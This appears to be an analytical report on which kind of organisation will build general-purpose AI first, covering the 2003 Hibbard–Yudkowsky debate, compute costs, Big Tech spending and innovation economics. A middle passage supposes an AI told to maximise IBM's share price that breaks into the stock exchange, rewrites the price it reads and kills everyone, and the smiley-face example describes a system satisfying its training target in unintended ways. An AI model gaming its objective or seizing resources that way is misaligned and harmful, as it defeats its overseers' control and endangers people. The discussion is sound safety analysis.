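# Whether a large established firm such as IBM will build general-purpose AI first, and what that implies for safety practice

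## The question and how it was first argued

General-purpose AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Unlike a chess program, it could learn law, write software and plan a laboratory's experiments. For more than twenty years people have disagreed about what kind of organisation will build it first. The candidates are a large company already rich from other business, a new company with no other purpose, a university or open project, and a government. The answer matters for safety because the builder decides how carefully to test the system and whether a bad result stops the work, and a company with shareholders makes those decisions under different pressures from a defence ministry.

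### What the terms cover

"Most intellectual work" is a vague threshold. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses a definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition puts intelligence on a scale but doesn't specify the point at which a system becomes general. Two honest observers could therefore disagree by years about when general-purpose AI arrived, and credit different builders.

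In this report, an established firm is a company that was already large and profitable in other businesses before it set out to build general-purpose AI, such as IBM, Google, Microsoft or Meta. A specialised lab is a company founded to build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, or DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Both definitions depend on a company's history, regardless of its present size, so we can use them to classify borderline cases but not to decide what those cases imply.

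DeepMind is the most awkward case to classify. It had the founders and purpose of a specialised lab, but since 2014 it has used Google's money and computers. If it builds general-purpose AI first, people who bet on established firms will say they were right, and people who bet on specialised labs will answer that Google had to buy one. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small research companies and have grown into giant firms with customers and revenue to protect. They still count as specialised labs here, but arguments that rely on a lab being small or having nothing to lose no longer apply to them.

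"First" is ambiguous too. An organisation can be first to invent the method, first to train a system that works, or first to deploy one to the public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later. The difference matters for safety because inventors who publish a method have almost no say over its later use. Whoever trains the system can test it and decide whether to deploy it, which would expose everyone else to it.

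### Hibbard against Yudkowsky, May 2003

An early and unusually explicit argument about these questions took place on two internet mailing lists. Its target was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the nonprofit that later renamed itself MIRI. The document described how one might design a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that stayed benevolent while it grew far more capable than people.

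In his policy chapter, he argued against regulation. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to handle the safety problem. He thought a government review board would help only if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, and that this benefit would have to be weighed against the damage from imposing the board's ideas on all the others. He also doubted that any law could ensure safety. A legislature can order programmers to write modular code, but a programmer who does not understand modularity will write code that only looks modular. He thought a safety law would have the same problem, because no court could verify the part that matters.

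Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked this on 9 May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He expected breakthrough ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want their work to serve everybody. But wealthy organisations would get hold of the ideas, because researchers publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire. A government might also seize the research and forbid publication, as he said governments had done with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful systems would then run on the "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

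On this account, the owners choose the system's values, whatever its researchers would prefer, and a corporation will choose profit while a government will choose political and military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make such organisations protect everyone's interests, much as the law already restrains the makers of cars and household chemicals. Of the three senses of "first", he expected individuals to be first to invent the system and rich organisations to be first to train and deploy it. He was right about the hardware, since developers now train the most capable models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

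Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world and that the danger is people doing it by accident. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. Enough computing power might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it, but they could not make it safe that way. People who fought over which values to give the system were, he wrote, "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought that fair values were not hard to think of, and that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones. The hard part was giving it any chosen values at all. He also said he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

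The point about brute force goes back to his 2001 text, where he pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above human level and sinks as computing power grows. (One of his examples of that growth was Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM planned for 2005.) The best current projects are like a row of peaks below the line, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest one. Every improvement in hardware therefore lets less able builders create AI, but it doesn't reduce the intelligence needed to work out how to make the system safe.

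This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own case against regulation. The brightest researchers stay ahead only while ability matters more than funding. Yudkowsky conceded that if differences in funding far outweigh differences in ability, safety will depend on how widely AI researchers have accepted a workable theory of it. Hibbard was in effect assuming that funding would decide who built general-purpose AI first.

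### Where they said they differed

Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied on 11 May 2003, addressing the assumptions one at a time and denying that he made several of them.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
| --- | --- |
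| AI systems are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; an intelligent system weighs long-term effects |
| Power is proportional to computing resources, and everyone has much the same methods | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms; powerful organisations will have the essential algorithms |
| There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI; everyone's systems improve at about the same rate | He did not recognise this as his view |
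| Anyone can give an AI any values, reliably | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They already regulate nuclear designs; regulating AI will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can understand the design choices on which a firm's interests and society's conflict, and that conflict matters more than the builders' competence | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense; AIs built for military victory may kill many people |

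The third row matters most. If a system can redesign itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier, the first project to reach that stage may leave everyone else behind before they can respond, and its system's aims will then settle the outcome. Without such a runaway, rivals can close the first project's lead. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a later essay by a sceptic, restates the argument that the first strong system's aims are decisive, and objects that this argument skips important steps and rests on major unjustified assumptions.

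Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought this was the real disagreement. In a message of 26 May 2003, Hibbard quotes him dividing the participants into two groups. Some expected a "hard takeoff", in which one system improves itself suddenly after a radical insight. Others expected a "soft" one, in which AI arrives gradually and regulators and reviewers have time to act. Hibbard placed himself nearer the second group. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or even decades more would pass before intelligence began to climb very fast. He granted that regulation would be too late if the change came too quickly for the public and government to react. His remedy therefore depends on much of the third assumption being true, although he had disowned that assumption two weeks earlier.

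He also answered the objection that regulation would slow law-abiding projects and let those that evade the law win. He replied that evasive projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their large computers and expert staff, while major corporations and government agencies would cooperate and contribute their resources. That answer works only if general-purpose AI needs resources too large to hide. If a small group could build it cheaply, the people who most needed regulating could evade the rules.

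Yudkowsky then asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no advocate of regulation had ever provided one. Hibbard offered a draft on 29 May 2003. It applied to any machine that learns and reaches a set speed, which he guessed at about 10^15 operations per second. Such a machine's only initial "reinforcement value", the thing it learns to pursue, had to be human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the stricter version, only a government project could build such machines. The looser version allowed licensed private projects if inspectors joined their design teams and the designers carried the burden of proof.

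He wanted N high enough to exempt weather forecasting and other programs with no prospect of intelligence, and low enough to catch anything much cleverer than a person. He guessed the figure from the opinions of various experts. He argued separately that inspectors could find illegal projects, because AI would almost certainly appear first in facilities like the big supercomputer centres of the day, which use enormous resources and employ many people. One of those centres ran at 4×10^13 operations per second. The threshold is now outdated, since a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that AI training uses. His argument about detection has held up better, because the largest projects still consume resources that an inspector could find.

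Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and wrote on 29 May 2003 that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that governments employ plenty of very smart people, such as the Manhattan Project's scientists, and that AI designers would have to satisfy regulators, as the makers of any dangerous technology must. Neither could point to a case that settled the disagreement. Nuclear inspectors work from a mature theory of how reactors fail, and in 2003 nobody had a comparable theory for AI.

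### Wrong aims and failed control

The two men were mostly worried about different things, and a later example from the same debate shows the difference. Suppose IBM builds a superintelligent system and tells it to maximise IBM's share price. One fear is of wrong aims, where the system does what IBM's executives have in mind and shareholders grow rich at everyone else's expense. The other is of failed control, where the builder cannot make the system pursue any chosen aim, good or selfish. In that case, the system breaks into the stock exchange, makes the exchange's computers read the share price from a number in the system's own memory, and then converts everything within reach into hardware for storing a larger number, killing everyone, including IBM's shareholders.

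IBM, like a builder with generous aims, would have to solve the control problem before it could build a system that raised the share price in a way the chief executive would approve of. After that, making the system serve shareholders instead of humanity might take only a small change to the code. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is too early to argue over values. Needing to solve the control problem also gives even a selfish firm a motive to be careful.

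Hibbard's own draft regulation shows how a well-meaning builder can fail to control an AI. Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy a happiness target of that kind, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. The system would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that a truly intelligent system would build a model of the world in which human happiness means family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him but had never made him think he should replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

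The debate was still going three years later, when *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quoted Yudkowsky's more careful version of his argument, which separates telling two things apart from classifying them as the builder would. In the example, a system is trained on three examples of human smiles, marked good, and a dozen of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked bad. It later encounters both real smiles and microscopic smiley faces. The rules "human smiles are good" and "smile-shaped things are good" both fit the training examples perfectly, and nothing in the new examples shows which rule the trainers meant. A more intelligent system will distinguish a face from a smiley more sharply, but will still have no reason to value them differently.

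Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that a system rewarded for matching that agreement would learn to match it. By then he had dropped his earlier idea of fixing in advance how the system would recognize happiness, and wanted it to keep learning to do so. But his answer assumed the point in dispute, that a system which agrees with people on the cases they have shown it will also agree with them on cases unlike any of those.

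The two worries are harder to separate inside a company than on paper, because an ordinary wish for profit can lead to failed control. Someone who fully understood that an uncontrolled system would ruin him too would not knowingly build one, but a firm in a hurry may not understand this, or its managers may prefer not to hear it. Even with a complete theory of safe design, building the safe version would probably take extra work, and software companies have often shipped first and met the standard later. Browser makers, for example, ignored published specifications for years under commercial pressure. Hibbard made much the same point when he warned that well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for "mildly selfish motives".

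Law and public pressure are the natural remedies for wrong aims. Preventing a failure of control requires understanding the system and having time to test it, and a builder with close rivals may feel unable to take that time. How much of each danger to expect depends on who the builder is. The questions are therefore which kind of organisation is likely to build general-purpose AI first, and how that affects the incentives to build it safely and the safety methods that would work.

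## The case that a large established firm gets there first

In 2003 Hibbard expected rich organisations to run the most powerful AI because only they could pay for the biggest computers. The modern case for an established firm also starts with the cost of computing. A model's capability rises with the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) used to train it, so a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, costs more than almost anyone can raise. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for one out of their profits from search, shopping, software and advertising. They also design their own chips, hold data that outsiders can't get, and can put a new model into products that billions of people already use. They can also buy a smaller company that gets ahead of them.

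In a blog post titled *Big and Rich v Small and Smart, who'll win the AI race?*, the privacy lawyer Fleischer (2025) writes that large established firms habitually use one monopoly to enter the next market. He expects smaller models to proliferate eventually, but after "an initial lead by the big models", which implies that the big firms will be first.

Some people also argue from precedent. A very clever person could perhaps have invented cheap gene sequencing in the 1990s and read the human genome alone, but nobody did, and nobody reached the moon on a small budget either. These examples support the claim that ambitious projects first succeed with large budgets, but they don't show that an established firm will provide the money. Governments paid for the moon landing and for most of the work on the genome.

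### What it costs to be at the frontier

AI researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict how much a model will improve when trained with more compute. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI market, that these laws make large investments less risky. A company can more easily approve a billion-dollar training run if it can estimate the result.

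Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold each year, or 125-fold over three years. Cost has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per dollar. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that continued, the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, too much for "all but the most well-funded organizations". Hardware made up about half to two-thirds of the cost of developing the models in the study, and research staff made up most of the rest.

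Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected costs to rise even faster. In April 2024 he said that a frontier training run cost about $100 million and would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper that argues against the cost barrier. Public estimates are well below that. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data up to July 2026 puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The data cover only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing.

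But the cost of the final training run understates the cost of being first. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. A frontier developer has to pay for ideas that fail as well as those that work, because it can't know in advance which will work.

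### Why scale favours a few producers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made an early version of the economic argument. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays however many customers it has, and running the model for one more customer is cheap. If training costs F, each unit of use costs c to supply, and the developer sells q units, then

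average cost = F/q + c.

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each batch of queries costs $1 to answer. A developer that sells one billion batches must charge $2 for each to break even, while one that sells ten billion can charge $1.10. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's customers therefore has to charge nearly twice as much, or lose money until it catches up. Two developers serving the same market also pay for training twice, so a single developer would serve it most cheaply. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. The same model can plan holidays and check computer code, which spreads the fixed cost over many industries.

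Vipra and Korinek expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among less capable models. A year later, their revised paper considered how the number of firms could change over time. The number a market can support is roughly the revenue left after running costs, divided by the fixed cost of staying in. If that revenue is $10 billion and each firm must spend $1 billion, the market can support ten firms. If the fixed cost then grows 2.4-fold each year while that revenue stays the same, the market can support four firms after one year and only one after two. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

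So far the number of firms in the market has grown. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original version. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. That last measure shows that buyers have a choice, but it is much weaker evidence of how many firms could build general-purpose AI first, because a cheap and mediocre model can qualify. The OECD also expects the concentration of chips, data and skills to get worse.

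Even if the number of producers does shrink, we can't tell from economies of scale which ones will survive. In 2023 OpenAI had the most customers to spread its costs over. People who expect the survivor to be a firm like Google or Microsoft therefore need some further reason, and they offer several.

One advantage of a large established firm is its data. Developers are running short of good public text, and many websites now block the programs that collect it. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's program. Google has its own supply from YouTube, and Meta has one from Facebook and Instagram. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls the data advantage "largely illusory", because developers train mostly on public text that any team can process. That described the early models well, but it becomes less true as the public text runs out. Developers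 can generate artificial data instead, but this requires more compute.

Large established firms also have an advantage in hiring. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and they learn from colleagues who do the same, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away. Distribution is a further advantage, because Google and Microsoft can add a model to the email and office software people already use.

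Korinek and Vipra write that the market could also become concentrated because a developer with a better internal model can use it to write code and build the next model faster. This is a gradual form of the self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about. It would help an established firm only if that firm was already ahead when it took hold.

### What the established firms spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on these assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table takes its figure for Microsoft's quarter from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

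| Firm | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
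| Together | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Alphabet alone has already committed itself to $924 billion of future purchases.

The spending in the table is for more than building general-purpose AI. Amazon says that most of its spending is for AWS, its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies. Fitzgerald also counted how often each firm mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Both companies present the spending to investors as a way to meet customers' demand, and some of those customers are rival AI developers.

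The claim that established firms pay from profits is also less true than it was. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, compares the four firms' investment with the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2025, they generated $144 billion more than they invested. In the same months of 2026, they generated $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion, which left almost nothing over. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

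Alphabet has started to use outside money, borrowing $28.7 billion and raising $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. A firm with $127.6 billion of quarterly revenue can presumably borrow on better terms than a young company with large losses. This advantage is real but smaller than the argument implies, because both kinds of company now depend on investors who could change their minds.

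### Buying whoever gets ahead

People who say that an established firm can buy the leader usually have DeepMind in mind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. By the end of 2013 its researchers had a program that learned to play several Atari video games from only the screen and the score. Google bought the company in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Facebook had reportedly been interested too.

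DeepMind had hardly any revenue when Google bought it, so Google was paying for a research team and taking on the cost of its salaries and computers. The team went on to build AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI group, and the combined unit now develops Google's Gemini models. The purchase was cheap by current standards. Its reported price would cover roughly one day of Google's capital spending, which averaged about $560 million a day in the latest quarter.

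This purchase evidently shaped expectations. In a 2017 internet forum discussion, one participant sorted the contenders into ten large companies, a hundred professors and start-ups, and a thousand eccentrics. He gave the large companies most of the probability, with Google at 50 percent, and expected Google to acquire any start-up or professor who built something meaningful. Another participant thought ten was too few and listed sixteen companies, including IBM, Samsung and Toyota, plus the Chinese government. He argued that firms competing to sell general cloud services would have to do much the same research as someone trying to build general-purpose AI. A sceptic replied that most researchers would not accept that equivalence.

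The forecast was a rough guess, but it is specific enough to check against what happened next. OpenAI and Anthropic did turn to large firms for money and computers. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. None of them bought either company, and OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024 made it far more expensive than DeepMind had been. Believing that Google is the likeliest single winner is also not enough reason to give it a 50 percent chance. If Google had a 20 percent chance and forty rivals had 2 percent each, Google would be the clear favourite but would still probably lose.

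Established firms have absorbed smaller developers without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and suggest that the start-ups sold partly because they saw that the market would support few developers as costs rose. Competition authorities have taken notice, and large firms are reportedly warier of buying AI companies than before. An established firm may also buy a technology to keep it from a rival, which economists call pre-emption. In either case, it has to act while the smaller company is still affordable and willing to sell.

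### Renting compute

A company can rent expensive computers, but the argument assumes that it must own them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Google's capital spending that quarter was about five times as much, although the comparison is loose because rent pays for a few months' use and capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years. That gap is large, but much smaller than the one between a start-up and Google in 2014.

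The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate was also a newcomer's. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, used about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4. Korinek and Vipra had already used xAI's rise into the top three within 17 months to show that anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts" could contest the market. Few people can spend as much as Musk, so xAI's rise is better evidence that a developer needn't be an established firm than that it can do without a fortune.

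A defender of the argument can reply that a lab depends on the cloud firm that rents it computing power. When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI once it had competing models of its own. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. A cloud firm that turned a lab away would have other customers waiting for the machines, so it has less commercial reason to keep a large lab happy than it would if demand were weak.

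Dependence could also become more serious. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand faster than the world's total supply. They can't do so indefinitely, because training compute grows fivefold a year while the computing power of newly sold chips grows only 2.5-fold. The largest runs therefore take up about twice as large a share of new supply each year, and a run that needed a sixteenth of it would need all of it four years later. Well before then, labs would find it hard to expand by outbidding other customers, and a firm with its own chips and data centres would have an advantage that rivals might not be able to buy. Google is the best placed because it has designed its own AI chips for years, though it gives up some of this advantage by selling them to other companies.

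### Copying a result cheaply

Efficiency gains are the other common objection. In May 2023 a senior Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier to keep competitors out. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the most capable models. But in January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1, which matched or beat o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. R1 reportedly cost under $6 million to train. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls this "a structural refutation of the cost narrative".

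DeepSeek's R1 is strong evidence that catching up is cheap, but a poor guide to the cost of being first. The $6 million figure covers only a final training run, not the research and experiments that came before it. DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's o1 that a model could be trained to reason at that level. As Epoch points out, when most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. A rich firm that learns a cheaper method can also apply it with a hundred times more compute.

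Cheap copying still weakens the argument indirectly, because it makes the investment less attractive. The OECD finds that a model typically stays among the best at its price for only a few months. A board that expects competitors to match a multibillion-dollar result within months might reasonably decide to let someone else go first.

### Having money and choosing to spend it

I think the weakest point of the argument from resources is that it has already failed once. When Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, the company had the profits, the chips, the data and DeepMind. In 2019 it had more papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, than any other organisation, with Stanford University a distant second. Yet OpenAI was the first to turn the transformer into a successful product, which nobody would have predicted from resources alone. Korinek and Vipra write that both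 of Google's AI groups "were caught by surprise" by the rapid rise of language models.

Google has since made up a lot of ground, and all four firms are spending heavily in 2026. Whether they can keep doing so depends partly on their shareholders. After Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, its shares fell by almost 13 percent in a day. The company lost about $500 billion of market value, or roughly two and a half years of its capital spending at the planned rate for 2026. Chittum reports that investors were worried about search revenue as well as the cost. Growth in that revenue had slowed from 17 percent to 12 percent in a single quarter, and some feared that AI was reducing the income that funds the rest of the company. Economists call this the replacement effect: an established firm gains less from a new product that displaces its own profits. The effect doesn't hold back a company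 founded to build AI, because it has no search business to lose.

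## The case that a company founded for the purpose gets there first

The idea behind the replacement effect comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a newcomer has a stronger reason to innovate than a firm with profits to protect. Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described circumstances in which the established firm has the stronger reason. The case for a specialised lab depends on which result applies to AI.

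### Replacement and pre-emption in numbers

Suppose an established firm has a market to itself and earns 100. A new technology would raise its profit to 150. If a newcomer gets the technology instead, the two will compete.

| Who gets the new technology | The firm earns | The newcomer earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The established firm | 150 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 40 | 60 |

If the firm expects no rival, the technology raises its profit from 100 to 150, a gain of 50. The newcomer's profit would rise from nothing to 60. The newcomer will therefore spend up to 60 to get the technology, while the firm will stop at 50, even though the firm would earn far more with it than the newcomer would. This is called the replacement effect, because two-thirds of the firm's 150 only replaces profit it already had.

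Now suppose the firm is sure that the newcomer will succeed unless the firm gets there first. The firm will earn 150 if it wins and 40 if it loses, so winning is worth 110. The newcomer still can't justify spending more than 60, so the firm can outbid it. The firm would even pay up to 60 to own the technology and leave it unused, because it would then earn 100 rather than 40. This is called pre-emption, and it works because competition reduces total profit from 150 for a single firm with the technology to 100 for two competitors combined.

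Most firms are neither blind to their rivals nor certain about them. Let p be the chance, in the firm's opinion, that the newcomer will succeed if the firm doesn't. Then

value of winning to the firm = 150 − [100(1 − p) + 40p] = 50 + 60p.

This exceeds the newcomer's 60 when p is greater than one in six. With these numbers, a firm that takes its rival even slightly seriously should outspend it, while one that dismisses its rival may lose to a company it could easily have beaten.

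### When each result holds

Gilbert later surveyed this literature, including his own result, in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). He writes that Arrow assumed nobody could compete with the monopolist, either in selling the old product or in inventing the new one. Arrow also assumed that an inventor could exclude imitators forever, and that the invention was a cheaper way to make an existing product.

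New products complicate the comparison because a monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side at different prices, and may therefore gain more than a newcomer that has only the new version. Gilbert concludes that newcomers are more likely to have the stronger incentive when firms compete hard over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete. General-purpose AI might well make web search obsolete, but today's chatbots haven't, and Google can put AI answers and ordinary results on the same page.

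Pre-emption works only if the biggest spender is certain to win, as in an auction, and the winner's patent blocks every other way into the market. AI research is not much like this, because money improves a lab's chances without guaranteeing a discovery, and competitors usually find another route to the same result.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replaced the auction with a race in which spending makes discovery more likely but not certain. In her model the established firm invests less than its challenger. Gilbert explains that this result is most secure when the invention is "drastic", meaning so much better than the old product that the old product no longer limits what the invention's owner can charge. In the example, a drastic invention would give a successful newcomer the whole 150 and leave the firm with nothing. Winning would then be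 worth 50 + 100p to the firm and 150 to the newcomer, so their incentives would match only if p were 1. If the old product is still a close substitute, the firm may again pre-empt the newcomer. Gilbert reports that, under plausible assumptions, the established firm can invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

A system that could do most intellectual work would surely be drastic in this sense. The theory therefore favours newcomers in the contest for general-purpose AI, and gives established firms better odds on modest improvements along the way. But it doesn't imply that today's specialised labs will stay ahead. Gilbert describes a version of Reinganum's model with a series of inventions, in which each winner becomes the next incumbent and invests less than its challengers. OpenAI now has a popular chatbot to protect, so in this model it is an incumbent that newer companies could overtake.

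The results also change if past research improves the chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that nobody can pull ahead if it doesn't, and contrasts this with models in which a tiny lead is enough to pre-empt a rival. Gilbert compares the leader in such a race to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking the wind. He also describes simulations with the opposite result, where the leader coasts on what it already knows and the follower works harder to catch up. Google's position after 2017 looks more like those simulations, though they weren't about AI.

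An established firm can also let the newcomer win and buy the technology afterwards. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that if firms can sell their patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting never happens. In the example, the newcomer would accept anything above 60 and the firm would pay up to 110, so both could gain from a sale. Google's purchase of DeepMind resembles this bargain, although it happened long before any general-purpose AI existed.

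Such a sale depends on the buyer recognising what the newcomer has. Google's founders tried to license their search method to Excite, then a well-known internet company, for $1.6 million, but Sergey Brin recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025) that Excite wasn't very interested. Salant also found no more reason to expect the established firm to buy the newcomer's patent than the reverse.

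### How a capable firm misses a new technology

A firm can have strong financial reasons to build something and still not build it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that a company organises its engineers and their communication around the parts of its existing product. This helps when the parts improve one at a time, but becomes a handicap when a new product combines familiar parts differently, because no team is responsible for the overall design. Their example was the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, whose leading manufacturers repeatedly lost their position when the design changed.

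Their theory fits Google fairly well. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and the company later used it to improve search. Both products already had teams and users. A general chatbot was a separate product that might answer a search user's question without showing any search results.

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) argues instead that good firms fail because they listen to their customers. Christensen studied hard disk drives because their product generations were short. Established manufacturers offered smaller drives that stored less to the makers of large computers, who said no. New companies sold the small drives to makers of desktop computers, then improved them until the makers of large computers wanted them too. Early language models could write passable poetry but invented facts, so they were similarly of no obvious use to the advertisers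 who were Google's paying customers.

Hard disks also provide the best measurement of the replacement effect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) fits an economic model to data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had substantially lower costs than newcomers and a strong motive to pre-empt them. Even so, their reluctance to compete with their own older drives explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between the two groups. Google and Microsoft have a similar combination of advantages in AI, so the result weakens the case that resources will be decisive. However, it is an estimate from one industry, and general-purpose AI is a much larger prize than a better disk drive.

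Gilbert's survey of the wider evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. He found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does. But large firms had an advantage in finding cheaper ways to make what they already sold, because they could apply each saving to more output.

An established firm also has a reputation to lose. Suppose that releasing the new product carries a one-in-five chance of a scandal that would wipe out the new profit and half of the old. The firm's expected profit would then be 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130, and its gain from the technology would fall from 50 to 30. If the same scandal left the newcomer with nothing, its expected profit would fall from 60 to 0.8 × 60 = 48. The firm loses more because its old profits are also at stake.

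Specialised labs also offer researchers financial rewards and a sense of purpose that a large company finds hard to match. An early employee with shares may become rich if the lab succeeds, while a salaried researcher at a big firm earns much the same either way. Some people join because they want to build general-purpose AI, or to make it safe, and they wouldn't stay to work on advertising. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had all left Google by 2023, most of them for start-ups. One of them, Noam Shazeer, left after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. He co-founded Character.ai, and Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal with that company.

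Shares become less attractive to recruits as a lab grows. Someone who joined OpenAI in late 2024 could not expect the gains that its first employees made.

### Google and the chatbot it held back

By 2022 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA. A Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, talked to it and decided it was sentient. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that Lemoine was talking to an early version of something like ChatGPT, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. The public couldn't use such a system until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

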